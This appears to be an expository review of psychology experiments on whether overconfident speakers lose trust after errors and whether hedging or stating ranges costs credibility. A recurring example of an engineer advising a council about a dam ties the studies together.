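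A categorical claim carries the greatest risk. If the councillor takes "It was 2019" to mean that the engineer is 100% certain, a single mistake would prove that she is a bluffer, because a calibrated engineer is never wrong when she is 100% certain. The councillor's belief in her main claim would then fall to 50%, however much the councillor had trusted her before, though real listeners would rarely take her so literally.

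The example uses invented numbers and also depends on two assumptions. The first is that bluffers are as likely as calibrated engineers to say "60%". If bluffers never hedge, anyone who does must be calibrated, and a mistake in a hedged detail should not reduce her credibility. The second is that calibration is a single trait, so that an engineer who is careless about dates is also careless about concrete. But an engineer might be bad with dates and excellent at judging dams. Generalising was more reasonable in the 2007 accident experiment, because the witness's accounts of the accident and of earlier activities both relied on the same person's memory of the same day.

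The example also fits the case of the identical twin. If the resemblance would have fooled anyone, a calibrated witness is as likely as a bluffer to name the wrong man. His mistake is then no evidence of which kind of witness he is, so belief in the rest of his testimony should return to its original level.

### Good grounds and lucky guesses

If listeners care about a speaker's reasons for being sure, a confident speaker should also lose credibility when she turns out to have been right by luck. *Speaker trustworthiness* (2023) reports two online experiments, one repeating the test with the twin and the other testing lucky guesses. The researchers adapted the accident story from the 2008 study and randomly assigned 108 native English speakers to the first experiment and 109 to the second.

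Participants again read two conflicting accounts of the accident. Both witnesses identified the same man as a passenger, but only one was confident about it. Participants rated each witness's credibility from 1 to 6 and chose which account they believed. They did this after reading the testimony, again after learning whether the identification was right, and again after learning how good the witnesses' evidence had been.

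In the first experiment, both witnesses picked the wrong man, but he had an identical twin who was also a friend of the driver. In the second, both picked the right man, but security footage showed that the man had his back turned the whole time, so neither witness could have seen his face.

| | After the testimony | After learning whether the identification was right | After learning about the evidence |
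|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong, with good evidence** | | | |
| Credibility of the confident witness | 4.38 | 2.67 | 4.07 |
| Credibility of the unsure witness | 3.79 | 4.10 | 3.94 |
| Participants who believed the confident witness's account | 63% | 22% | 63% |
| **Right, with poor evidence** | | | |
| Credibility of the confident witness | 4.42 | 4.79 | 3.43 |
| Credibility of the unsure witness | 4.03 | 4.10 | 3.94 |
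| Participants who believed the confident witness's account | 65% | 74% | 49% |

The confident witness's rating fell 1.71 points, about a third of the scale, because of the mistaken identification. The unsure witness, who had named the same wrong man, gained 0.31 points. When participants heard about the twin, the confident witness regained about four fifths of the lost points, whereas the 2008 study had found no lasting loss.

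In the second experiment, the confident witness initially gained from being right. Footage then showed that neither witness could have seen the passenger's face. The confident witness's rating fell by 1.36 points, to below the unsure witness's, although the participants knew of no mistakes he had made. The unsure witness's rating barely changed.

Being too cautious did not lower the unsure witness's rating either. When his hesitant identification turned out to be right, his average rating went from 4.03 to 4.10, which is not a reliable change. We would expect a similar result from the dam example, where a correct detail stated at 60% confidence slightly raises belief in the engineer's main claim. Hedging still puts a witness at a disadvantage, because more people believe his confident rival at the start. Listeners can also penalise hedged forecasts that seem to have gone wrong.

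At the end of both experiments, participants' credibility ratings did not match their choices about whom to believe. After hearing about the twin, participants rated the two witnesses about equally credible, but 63% believed the confident one's account. After seeing the footage described, they rated the confident witness as clearly less credible, but about half still believed him. His confidence apparently still helped him when participants had to choose. The content of the accounts can't explain this, because the researchers varied which account came from the confident witness.

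*Speaker trustworthiness* concludes that having good evidence matters more than being right. The final ratings support that conclusion, since the confident witness scored 4.07 when he was wrong for a good reason and 3.43 when he was right by luck. But participants always learned about the evidence last, so it may have had more effect because it was fresh in their minds. The footage may also have made the confident witness look like a liar, which is worse than overestimating how well he could see. A fairer comparison of evidence and accuracy would have varied the order and used weak evidence that was less suggestive of lying.

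Other research supports the idea that people care about evidence as well as truth. *Speaker trustworthiness* describes experiments, published by Kneer in 2018, in which participants thought a speaker could properly assert a false claim if he had good evidence for it, but not a claim he believed on poor evidence. In a 2011 study by Einav and Robinson, even four-year-olds would rather learn from someone who had been right unaided than from someone equally accurate who had relied on help. So children seem to notice how a person came to be right before they start comparing confidence with accuracy.

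Poor evidence can make a confident speaker less believable even when listeners don't know whether she was right. Lebensfeld describes a series of experiments with Laura Smalarz in which people read about witnesses who had identified a criminal. Some readers learned of a problem, such as distance, poor light or the witness being drunk. This reduced their belief in highly confident witnesses more than in moderately confident ones, so they believed both at similar rates. The effect was weaker, but didn't disappear, when an expert testified that highly confident witnesses are reliable even after a poor view.

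The readers may have trusted the confident witnesses too little. Some researchers argue that highly confident identifications are very likely to be accurate even after a poor view, if the police use an unbiased line-up and record the witness's confidence immediately. So people who want confidence to match evidence can misjudge how good the evidence is. Lebensfeld also tested whether readers discounted these witnesses because they thought the witnesses were badly calibrated. The results didn't support that explanation, but the attempt to change how well calibrated the witnesses seemed may not have worked.

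### A bad guide or a broken commitment?

The explanation so far is that a confident error makes a speaker look like a worse guide. In *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, Vullioud, Clément and colleagues (2017) propose that listeners also hold her to a commitment. In their account, listeners have reason to be wary because speakers can abuse communication, but a speaker can reassure them by accepting a penalty if her claim proves unreliable. Sounding confident can therefore work like the car dealer's warranty, with her reputation at stake instead of money.

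In the first three of their four experiments, Vullioud and colleagues gave participants the same advice from a confident adviser and an unconfident one. Participants were more likely to follow the confident adviser, but when the advice turned out to be bad, they came to trust the unconfident one more.

That result fits either explanation, so the third and fourth experiments compared confidence with competence. Some participants chose between a confident and an unconfident adviser, and followed the confident one. Others chose between a more competent and a less competent adviser, and followed the more competent one. When the advice turned out to be wrong, trust in the confident adviser fell further than trust in the competent one. Vullioud and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that the confident adviser had persuaded people by vouching for the advice, which the competent one hadn't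 needed to do.

But someone who is only trying to estimate reliability could react in the same way. Suppose a listener trusts a competent adviser because she has been right 19 times out of 20. One more mistake lowers her success rate from 95% to about 90%. The same mistake would lower trust much more in a confident adviser with no known record. In the dam example, one confident mistake reduced belief in the main claim from 86% to 63%. To rule out this explanation, experimenters would need to show that the mistake was equally informative about both advisers.

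The identical twin excuse is another way to compare the two accounts. If listeners only want to know how reliable a witness is, a complete excuse should restore all their trust. If they punish broken commitments, some loss of trust might remain, because the witness still vouched for something false. The 2023 experiment found a small remaining loss, which its researchers interpret as a penalty for an unfulfilled commitment. However, some participants may have doubted that the twin fully explained the mistake, and the 2008 study found no remaining loss.

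A commitment theory can also allow for excuses. *Speaker trustworthiness* draws on the work of the philosopher Katherine Hawley, who argued that a trustworthy person keeps her commitments and avoids making ones she can't keep. The witness fooled by a twin fails only the first requirement, and he could hardly have known he would. The witness who never saw the passenger's face fails the second, even though his claim happens to be true. On this version of the theory, trust should fall and recover much as it does when listeners judge calibration.

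Some evidence suggests that a broken commitment can damage trust even when nobody has claimed to be sure of anything. In *Does Lexical Coordination Affect Epistemic and Practical Trust?*, Pozzi, Bangerter and Mazzarella (2024) had people make up names for strange objects in an online game with two scripted partners, whom they believed were real. At first, both partners used the player's names. In the next round, one kept using them while the other changed the names of three of the six unfamiliar objects. Pozzi and colleagues regard the shared names as an implicit agreement, which the second partner broke.

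Players then preferred the consistent partner for another game, by 69% to 31%. Another group said they would rely more on the consistent partner's advice in future, rating it 3.90 out of 5 against 3.37 for the other partner's. But when they had to choose between the partners' advice on a particular question, only 55% chose the consistent partner's, a difference that could easily be chance. In an earlier experiment, a partner who had never adopted some of the player's names lost no trust, so breaking the agreement seems to have caused the loss of trust. However, a partner who keeps changing names is also harder to play with, and players may just have been avoiding a worse teammate.

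A better test would separate what a speaker believes from what she promises her listeners. Suppose a witness writes in a private diary that he is certain of the passenger's identity, and the police later find the diary. If he is wrong, the diary is evidence of poor calibration, but he hasn't vouched for anything to anyone. Experimenters could compare him with a witness who made the same mistaken claim in court. If people lose equal trust in both, they are probably judging calibration. If they lose more trust in the courtroom witness, his commitment to his listeners must account for some of the loss.

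Another test would use an adviser already known to be overconfident. Suppose listeners have learned from hundreds of her earlier claims that when she says she is 95% sure, she is right 70% of the time. One more mistake should hardly change their estimate of her reliability. If they still want to dock her pay, even though they will never need her advice again, they are punishing her for breaking a commitment.

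## When does overconfidence go unpunished?

An overconfident speaker usually keeps her advantage when listeners can't easily find out that she was wrong. She may keep some of it even after they find out, if she never tied her confidence to a definite claim, or if they know her record but don't apply it to their next decision. Participants in the witness experiments faced none of these obstacles. They learned of the error soon after reading the testimony, without any effort, and knew exactly who had made it and how sure he had been.

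### The price of checking

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, varied how easily people could check an adviser. Participants guessed people's weights from photographs, as in Radzevick and Moore's market for advice, but the advisers didn't compete for customers. Each participant had a single fictional adviser, whose confidence and accuracy the researchers set.

In the first study, 184 people, mostly students, estimated the weights of people in ten head-and-shoulders photographs. For each photograph, they divided 100% among ten-pound ranges to show how likely they thought each range was. They then saw which range their adviser favoured and how sure the adviser was, and could revise their answer. The researchers told them that the adviser had seen a full-body picture. More accurate answers gave participants a better chance of winning a $100 prize.

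Two of the four possible advisers were about 95% confident on average, and the other two about 30%. At each confidence level, one adviser got the first five photographs right and the other got all five wrong, by at least two weight ranges. Participants saw the true weight after each of these photographs. They then received advice on five more, without confidence ratings or feedback, and rated the adviser on qualities such as competence and reliability.

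Five misses in a row are strong evidence that an adviser who claims to be 95% sure each time is overconfident. If she were calibrated and her errors were independent, this would happen about three times in ten million. An adviser who is right 30% of the time would miss five in a row about one time in six.

Participants penalized misplaced confidence, at least in their ratings. Among advisers who were always wrong, the confident one scored 2.23 for credibility on a five-point scale, and the unsure one scored 2.84. Among accurate advisers, the confident one scored higher, 4.00 to 3.67.

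Participants moved 84% of the way towards the advice of accurate advisers and 54% of the way towards that of inaccurate ones, but the adviser's confidence made no reliable difference to how far they moved. They thought less of the overconfident adviser than of the unsure one who was just as inaccurate, yet followed both to about the same extent.

Sah and colleagues suggest that their measure of influence may have been less reliable than the ratings, or that people may not notice everything that sways them. A simpler possibility is that once an adviser has been wrong five times out of five, a listener has little reason to care how sure she sounded. Her next answer is probably no less reliable than that of anyone else with the same record, so a listener may think badly of her for being overconfident without having a further reason to ignore her.

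The second study, with 377 people and five photographs, varied the feedback. Some participants learned after each photograph how far off the adviser had been, and others did not. A third group could buy this information for one lottery ticket per photograph, and could earn at most two tickets on each.

| Feedback on the adviser | Credibility of confident advisers | Credibility of unsure advisers | Influence of confident advisers | Influence of unsure advisers |
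|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 3.40 | 3.62 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 3.54 | 3.20 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| For a price | No reliable difference | No reliable difference | 0.77 | 0.54 |

The figures combine accurate and inaccurate advisers, and neither difference in the top row is reliable. With free feedback, accuracy mattered far more than confidence. Participants again gave the lowest credibility rating, 2.39, to the confident adviser who was always wrong.

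Without feedback, participants almost copied the confident advisers' answers but did not fully believe in the advisers. They gave a confident and accurate adviser an average credibility rating of 3.54, compared with 4.41 from participants whose free feedback had shown that she was accurate. Yet she influenced both groups about equally. Sah and MacCoun (2011) had presented an earlier version of this work as *Unconvinced but Persuaded*, a title that describes the participants without feedback well.

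People can reasonably adopt an adviser's answer while trusting her only moderately, if they have nothing better to go on. The participants had only a picture of someone's face, and they knew that the adviser had seen more. The councillors might likewise follow an engineer's advice without fully trusting it if they had only one engineer.

Confidence can protect a speaker from scrutiny. In the group that had to pay for feedback, 35% of participants with a confident adviser bought it at least once, compared with 53% of those with an unsure adviser. Over five photographs, participants with a confident adviser bought feedback 0.63 times on average, and those with an unsure adviser bought it 1.58 times. The adviser's accuracy made no difference to how often people checked.

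Participants who never bought feedback moved 83% of the way towards the advice of confident advisers and 42% of the way towards that of unsure ones. Among those who did buy it, the figures were 67% and 68%, so sounding confident gave advisers no advantage. Sah and colleagues caution that participants chose for themselves whether to buy feedback, so the two groups may have differed to begin with. The difference in how often people bought feedback is firmer evidence, because the researchers assigned the confident and unsure advisers at random.

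Declining to check could be a sensible choice. The feedback arrived only after the participant's final answer on a photograph, so it could improve only later answers, and after the last photograph there were none. Checking is also worth less to someone who presumes that the adviser is calibrated. Suppose a councillor is certain that an engineer who says "95%" is right 95% of the time. He expects to find a mistake in only one claim out of 20, and he would put any mistake he found down to bad luck. He has no reason to pay for information that could not change his mind. He would reason the same way if the engineer were bluffing, so the bluff would go unchecked.

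### Status after exposure

Colleagues can keep respecting an overconfident person for reasons unrelated to any one claim. In *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence*, Anderson, Brion and colleagues (2012) proposed that people gain social status by being overconfident, which they defined as believing they are better than others when their performance doesn't support it. In three of the six studies, overconfident people gained higher status, both in groups that met briefly and in groups that lasted longer. Some of these studies observed natural differences in overconfidence, while others created it experimentally. A fourth study examined the behaviour that makes overconfident people seem competent.

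These groups mostly had little chance to discover how able each member was, so the results could be another case of missing feedback. *When Overconfidence Is Revealed to Others* (Kennedy, Anderson and Moore, 2013) addressed this with three studies in which group members learned how well the overconfident person had actually performed. They still viewed that person positively. The researchers concluded that the status gained from overconfidence outweighed any loss from exposure.

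Status in a group depends on more than accuracy, which may explain the apparent conflict between this finding and the low ratings for Sah and colleagues' overconfident advisers. Someone who speaks up, keeps the others working and seems at ease may be a welcome colleague even if she scores lower than she expected. The weight advisers supplied only a number and a percentage, so they could not show such qualities. Participants could also use the advisers' answers to win money, so a wrong answer harmed them directly.

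Overrating oneself is also a vaguer offence than making a false claim. If the confident engineer believes she is the best in the county and turns out to be average, the council learns something about her vanity, but not that any particular thing she told them about the dam was wrong. The status studies are therefore weak evidence that a speaker could keep her standing after a conspicuous error in a claim her audience had relied on.

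### Confidence without a claim

Whether speakers suffer when they are shown to be overconfident can depend on how they expressed their confidence. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues tested this in a series of experiments in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (2019). Participants gave their impressions of possible collaborators or advisers who were either overconfident or cautious, and then learned how well each person had performed. Some of these people expressed their confidence or caution in words, and others only through nonverbal behaviour.

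Overconfidence helped at first, whether people expressed it verbally or nonverbally. Once participants knew how the person had performed, they viewed someone who had voiced too much confidence less favourably than someone cautious. But they still preferred an overconfident person to a cautious one if the overconfident person had shown it only nonverbally.

The researchers attribute this to plausible deniability. A speaker who says "I'm certain it was 2019" can't easily deny having been certain. If she instead sits upright and answers briskly, she gives the same impression without saying anything the file could contradict. Listeners may decide that she is just an energetic person, or that they read too much into her posture.

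Nonverbal overconfidence did harm a person's reputation, however, when it was clearly tied to a claim that could be shown to be false. If someone asks the engineer whether the last inspection was in 2019 and she nods firmly, the nod counts as an answer. So when her confident manner goes unpunished, she is probably protected more by not making a claim than by not speaking.

This also helps explain why the witness experiments found such clear penalties. The witnesses appeared only in writing, so they expressed confidence only through their words, and the experimenters had paired that confidence with specific facts. In a live hearing, witnesses would also convey confidence through tone and bearing, which might still impress jurors who had stopped trusting a particular statement.

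### A record in plain view

Free feedback on definite answers should remove these obstacles, but listeners may still use it poorly. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues tested this with 89 people and seven artificial advisers in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (2026). Participants watched a cloud of dots for half a second and judged which way it was drifting, which was hard because only some of the dots moved together. They marked a direction and estimated the probability that it was accurate. They then saw an adviser's answer and confidence, revised their own answer, and saw the correct direction. They did this 54 times with each adviser and earned more for accurate answers.

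The advisers were programs based on each participant's own results. One was right 20 percentage points more often than the participant, and another 20 points less often. Two matched the participant's accuracy, but one was 20 points more confident on average and the other 20 points less. Another two differed in how well their confidence distinguished their right answers from wrong ones, and the last had the same profile as the participant.

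In the first experiment, 46 participants had to learn about the advisers from feedback alone. On average, they were 69% confident in their own first answers and right 46% of the time. For a participant with exactly these averages, both advisers would also be right 46% of the time. The more confident adviser would be 89% sure and so extremely overconfident, while the less confident adviser would be 49% sure and very nearly calibrated.

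Participants still gave the overconfident adviser more weight. In Zonca and colleagues' analysis, ten extra points of average confidence raised an adviser's influence by about 0.03, almost exactly as much as ten extra points of accuracy did. A 40-point difference in average confidence between two advisers therefore implies a difference in influence of about 0.11.

The researchers calculated the best possible final answer on each trial from the information available at that point, to see how far participants fell short. An ideal listener would have responded about three times as strongly to differences in accuracy as they did. The researchers argue that listeners should ignore average confidence when advisers are equally accurate, but their calculation gave it about half as much weight as participants did. So perhaps only half of the overconfident adviser's extra influence was a mistake.

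But participants also gave too little weight to changes in an adviser's confidence. When an adviser was surer than usual, participants moved further towards the advice, but not as far as they should have. They used changes in their own confidence nearly as well as they should have. With the adviser whose confidence best separated right answers from wrong ones, their final accuracy was eight points below what was achievable.

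In the dam example, this would mean that the councillors are too impressed by an engineer who always sounds sure, and take too little notice when her usually doubtful colleague says he is certain. His certainty is more informative than hers because he doesn't express it about everything.

Perhaps participants hadn't worked out what the advisers were like. They had a fair idea of the advisers' accuracy, rating the best one about ten points above themselves and the worst about six points below. But they couldn't reliably tell which adviser's confidence was informative from trial to trial. So in the second experiment, before each of 43 new participants worked with an adviser, the researchers showed them their own and the adviser's accuracy and average confidence, and a graph of how confident each had been when right and when wrong.

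This barely helped. Participants still gave average confidence too much weight and accuracy too little, and their use of advice was no closer overall to the ideal, although they did respond more appropriately when an adviser was surer than they were on a particular trial. Even when the screen described an adviser as 20 points more accurate, participants relied so much on their own judgment that they would have scored four points higher by copying all of the adviser's answers.

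Zonca and colleagues conclude that people struggle to use general knowledge about an adviser to adjust each decision. This is plausible given the design of the second experiment, which showed participants the adviser's record once, before the 54 trials, but included a new statement of confidence with every piece of advice. Participants also received no instructions on how to use the record. They might do better if each piece of advice came with "right 46% of the time" instead of "89% sure".

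These results conflict less with those of Sah and colleagues than they first appear to. When feedback was free in the second weight study, participants moved 0.09 further towards confident advisers than unsure ones, a difference that could have been due to chance. The dots experiment implies a similar difference of 0.11, and a small effect was easier to detect there because each participant made hundreds of decisions. But the first weight study showed no such tendency, so we can't be sure that the effect exists in both tasks.

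The dots experiments measured the advisers' influence, not whether participants liked or trusted them. The researchers deliberately gave the advisers no intentions or social character. A participant might have thought poorly of the overconfident program and still followed it, as people did with the weight advisers. People might also hold overconfidence against a human adviser more readily, because they can blame a human for breaking a commitment.

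Even people who check advisers' records carefully can favour the overconfident one. In Price and Stone's experiments, as Sah and colleagues describe them, two financial advisers were each correct on 18 of 24 stocks, but the extreme adviser's stated confidence was always 15 points higher than the moderate one's. Suppose the moderate adviser says "75%" every time and the extreme one says "90%". On each of the 18 stocks they get right, the extreme adviser's figure is closer to the outcome. A client who compared the advisers after each stock would rate the extreme one better 18 times and the moderate one better six times.

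The moderate adviser is still the better forecaster, because the extreme adviser's six errors are much larger. A common way to score such forecasts is to square the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the prediction came true and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and the moderate adviser averages 0.19 while the extreme one averages 0.21. To see who was overconfident, a client would need to calculate these scores, or at least compare the extreme adviser's stated 90% with 18 correct out of 24, and few people do this in their heads.

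### Pundits

Political commentators have nearly all of these protections. Their predictions are often vague, the outcome may be years away, and almost nobody tracks their accuracy. Philip Tetlock surveyed political experts and reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that those most in demand were more overconfident than colleagues who received little public attention.

Tetlock also described how experts defended failed predictions. Some said that they were wrong only about the timing, or that the event had nearly happened. Such excuses are useful because they are sometimes true. An audience that can't rule them out is in the position of the participants who heard about the identical twin, except that nobody has confirmed the experts' excuses.

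Tetlock's finding shows that overconfident experts can have successful media careers, but not that audiences reward their overconfidence. Producers may choose guests who are lively or who tell a simple story, and such people may also tend to be overconfident. Fame might also make experts surer of themselves. And since viewers rarely see a commentator's predictions next to the results, we can't infer from their continued attention how they would react if they did.

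Sah and colleagues contrast political candidates and management consultants with weather forecasters and sports tipsters. When a forecaster says there is a 90% chance of rain tomorrow, people can soon compare the forecast with the weather. She makes a new forecast every day, so her audience has some chance of noticing if she is overconfident. A consultant who says a merger will "transform the business" gives the client no date or measure for judging whether it did. On matters of opinion, there may be no agreed standard for judging whether a speaker was right.

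### What a penalty requires

The engineer's mistake about the dam inspection meets every condition for a penalty. She named a year that the file shows to be wrong, and she said she was sure, so the councillors can't excuse the mistake as a guess. Any of them can read the file at the town hall in five minutes.

If she had said that the dam was inspected "fairly recently", 2016 might have been recent enough. If she had relied on a date from the council's own clerk, the councillors might have blamed the clerk. They will hold her overconfidence against her only if they can trace the error to her, judge that she had no good reason to be so sure, and remember how sure she was. Her certainty is easier to remember after "I'm certain it was 2019" than after an hour of assured answers.

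Now suppose the file is in an archive three hours away. With the figures used earlier for engineers who say they are 95% sure, there is a 14% chance that the date is wrong. Finding that it is wrong would lower a councillor's belief that the dam will hold from 86% to 63%. That is well worth knowing if it would change the council's decision, but each councillor has only one vote and would rather somebody else made the trip. So an engineer can escape exposure even when checking would clearly benefit the council as a whole.

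The speaker can still be exposed if only one councillor visits the archive, because he can tell the others what he found. In Sah and colleagues' experiment, each participant had to buy feedback privately and could not share it. A public speaker may face a rival, a journalist or a fact-checker who is willing to check her claims on everyone's behalf. The experiment may therefore understate how often a prominent speaker's errors come to light, though the correction still has to reach the people who heard the original claim.

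Even when the whole council learns of the error, its members may think less of the engineer but listen to her no less than to an equally inaccurate colleague who had hedged. The weight studies found that pattern when feedback was free and the adviser had been wrong every time. This is a real penalty for an engineer who cares about her reputation, but it may hardly matter to one who only wants to win the next vote.

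## Does hedging cost a speaker trust?

A speaker loses little or no trust by hedging if she gives a number or a range for what might happen. She can lose more if she sounds unsure of herself or leaves her doubt vague. The doubtful engineer did both when he told the council that the dam "probably won't" hold, "though I'm far from sure".

An engineer who tells councillors that a dam will "probably" fail may be uncertain about the event itself. Nobody knows how much rain will fall, so even another engineer who had spent months on the survey and had no doubts about her work might put the chance of failure at 60%. He may also doubt his own judgment, because he rushed the survey or has never worked on an earth dam. And since "probably" could mean 55% or 90%, the councillors can't tell how worried he is.

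### Uncertain advice and unsure advisers

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies, with 4,806 participants, that separated advisors' doubt about the event from their doubt about themselves. In the first six, people predicted the results of that day's basketball or baseball games and earned more for correct predictions. Before each prediction, they read advice from a different person. The advice was always good because the researchers took it from betting markets.

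Some advisers began with "I am not sure, but I think", and others did not. The researchers also varied the advice itself, so an adviser might say flatly that the Chicago Cubs would win, give them a 57% chance, or predict a range for the total score. Participants then rated how persuasive the advice was and how knowledgeable, competent, credible and trustworthy the adviser seemed. The table gives the results as reported in *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), a blog post that quotes the paper at length.

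| Wording | Rating compared with advice that lacked this wording |
|---|---|
| "I am not sure, but ..." | Lower |
| "I am very confident that ..." | Higher |
| "There is a 57% chance that ..." | Higher |
| "There is about a 57% chance that ..." | Higher |
| "I am X% confident that ..." | About the same |
| A range of scores | No lower |
| "... will probably win" | Lower |

In the last two studies, participants chose between two advisers. When one made a flat prediction and the other gave an approximate chance, most participants chose the one who gave the chance. The share who chose the second adviser was 82.4% when she gave the chance and 16.2% when she made the flat prediction.

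This may not contradict Price and Stone, whose students preferred the extreme financial adviser, because both of those advisers gave probabilities, whereas Gaertig and Simmons compared advice that gave a probability with advice that didn't. In Gaertig and Simmons's seventh study, which they ran in a laboratory, people's preference for uncertain advice was stronger when the stated probability was larger. An adviser who says "70%" may therefore lose little trust to a rival who says "it will happen", and more to one who says "90%".

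Sport is also a favourable setting for hedging. Fans have seen plenty of upsets, so they have good reason to doubt anyone who claims to know who will win a close game. Councillors might be less forgiving of an engineer who hedges about whether a dam is safe if they think a competent engineer can find out.

The blogger, who prepares population projections for local councils, had expected decision-makers to dislike uncertainty because planners usually ask for a single number, but concluded that "they prefer advisors who are certain about their uncertainty". Planners could both ask for a single number and prefer such advisors. A planner can trust a range more than a single figure and still need one figure to decide how many schools to build.

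The difference between doubt about the event and doubt about oneself doesn't fully explain the results. Participants rated "I am 57% confident" as highly as a flat prediction, even though it describes the adviser's state of mind, and they marked down "probably", which describes the game. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) calls "probably" the one exception, since participants did not mind an adviser who said that the Cubs were "more likely" to win. Vagueness can't be the whole explanation, because "more likely" is no more exact than "probably". One guess is that "will probably win" sounds like a retreat from "will win", while "more likely to win" sounds like a complete claim.

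Listeners may not care much whether a speaker says "There is a 70% chance" or "I am 70% sure." The first suggests that the outcome depends on luck, while the second suggests that the speaker lacks some information. Across five experiments in a doctoral thesis, *The Role of Adviser Confidence during Advice-Taking*, Woo (2025) found that people paid limited attention to whether advisers chose the expression that suited the situation.

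Woo also found that when the available information was clear, people often became less confident in their own answer if an adviser agreed with it but sounded uncertain. This happened most consistently when they had been much surer than an expert. They seem to have taken the expert's doubt as a sign that they had missed something.

### Does a range make advice more persuasive?

Gaertig and Simmons (2023) measured whether people act on advice, which ratings of an adviser don't show. Their paper, *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied ...*, reports 12 studies with 17,615 participants. In ten of the studies, people forecast a sports score, such as the total points in a football game, and then saw the forecast of a statistical model or, in one study, a human adviser. Some participants saw only a best guess, such as 45 points. Others also read that there was a 75%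 chance of a total between 30 and 60. In most of the studies, participants then chose whether to submit their own forecast or the adviser's, and earned money if the one they submitted was accurate.

Participants chose the adviser's forecast about 3 percentage points more often when it came with a range. The difference ran in this direction in nine of the ten sports studies and was statistically significant in five of them. The effect is small, but the opposite of what we would expect if people disliked uncertainty. The effect did not depend on whether participants had first seen the adviser's earlier forecasts beside the results, some of which inevitably fell outside the range.

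Greater trust is only one possible reason for the effect. A range also lets listeners check their own guesses. Someone who predicted 75 points and learns that the likely range ends at 60 may abandon her guess without thinking any better of the adviser. Gaertig and Simmons suggest both explanations, but their results don't show which is right.

Adding a range also made poor advice more persuasive. In one study, researchers gave some participants advice so bad that they would have done better to ignore it, and adding a range increased its influence at least as much as it did for good advice.

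### Numbers, words and existing facts

The council may also want to know how many people live below the dam. That number already exists, but estimates of it can be uncertain. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, with 5,780 people in all, on how people react to uncertainty about existing facts.

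In the first, 1,122 people read a short report on UK unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. The unemployment report gave the number of unemployed people as 1,484,000. One group read only this figure. A second also read a minimum of 1,413,000 and a maximum of 1,555,000, and a third read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". All then rated their trust from 1 to 7.

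| | Figure alone | With a range in numbers | With uncertainty in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the writers of the report | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

Only uncertainty expressed in words reliably lowered trust, and it lowered trust in the number more than trust in the writers. Van der Bles and colleagues then combined this experiment with three more and measured the effects with Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two groups by the typical spread of individual ratings. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. A numerical range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 and trust in the source by 0.03. Uncertainty expressed in words lowered trust in the number by 0.55 and trust in the source by 0.21.

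If the ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.55 means that the average reader of a plain figure trusts it more than about 71% of those who read the verbal hedge. For a numerical range, the *d* of 0.03 puts that share at 51%, where 50% would mean no difference, so the range barely reduces trust in the source.

Lower trust in the number isn't necessarily a loss. A reader who learns that unemployment figures are estimates ought to rely on the exact figure a little less. The speaker should worry more if readers start to doubt her, which happened mainly with the verbal hedge.

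The comparison between numbers and words wasn't quite like for like. The range put the true figure within 5% of the estimate, while "somewhat higher or lower" didn't specify the gap, and readers judged the figure to be much more uncertain when they saw that phrase. But the second experiment suggests that better wording would not have helped much. When the researchers halved or doubled the range, or changed "somewhat" to "slightly" or "a lot", readers still noticed the doubt, but their sense of how uncertain the figure was hardly changed.

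Small differences in presentation sometimes affected trust. In the third experiment, which had 1,200 participants, readers trusted a fall in unemployment of "116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)" about as much as the figure alone. They trusted it about half a point less when the same margin appeared as "±99,000", or when the article gave the range without the central figure. The plus-or-minus sign did not reliably lower trust in the fourth experiment, so it may not matter much in general. Calling the figure "estimated" did not lower trust, but it also did not make readers think the figure was any less certain.

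The fourth experiment used a nationally representative sample and figures on migration, a subject that divides the British public. People hostile to immigration trusted the official figures less from the outset, but a hedge affected them no differently than it did other readers. The fifth took place on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about a real article. Some saw an unemployment rate of 3.9%, and others saw the same rate followed by "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Those who saw the range thought the rate was slightly less certain, but trusted it and the statisticians behind it just as much. These readers had volunteered to answer questions and already thought well of the statisticians, so they may have been more inclined than most people to trust the figures.

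AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of artificial intelligence, concludes in its *Paper Summary* that expressing uncertainty in numbers to the public "is fine". That is a fair summary for statistics about the present, but warnings are about the future, and van der Bles and colleagues acknowledge that people may find uncertainty about the future harder to deal with.

### Doubt with and without limits

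*Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (Stanford News, 2019) describes an experiment by Howe and colleagues (2019) on a representative sample of 1,174 American adults. Participants read that scientists expected global warming to raise sea level by about four feet over the next century. One group read only this, a second also read a worst case of seven feet, and a third read both the worst case and a best case of one foot.

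Adding the best and worst cases to the four-foot estimate raised the share of people with high trust in the scientists by 7.9 percentage points. Adding only the worst case brought no such gain. Half of the participants also read that storm surge could make the effects worse "in unpredictable ways", and this erased the gain from giving both cases. Stanford News reports that the share with high trust was 4.9 points lower among people who read the storm surge statement than among those who read only the four-foot estimate. The pattern was the same for Democrats and Republicans and at every level of education.

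The researchers conclude that people accept uncertainty when it has limits, and lose trust when scientists say that the full consequences can't be quantified. The width of the range can't have been the problem, since one to seven feet is very wide. But the storm surge statement, besides removing a limit, introduced another danger that could only make matters worse. The worst-case message also emphasized the danger, and it didn't raise trust either. Perhaps readers trust scientists who mention a best case because it shows that they aren't just trying to frighten people. An experiment could test this by adding an unpredictable factor that might reduce the damage.

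The 7.9-point gain also contrasts with the findings of van der Bles and colleagues, who never saw a hedge increase trust. A likely reason is that people already expect forecasts to be uncertain. Howe points out in *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?* that people who hear a forecast of 67 °F expect the real temperature to fall somewhere around it. A scientist who predicts exactly four feet a century ahead may therefore seem to be claiming too much. Few people think of the unemployment rate as uncertain, so a range around it surprises them and makes the figure seem less reliable than they had supposed.

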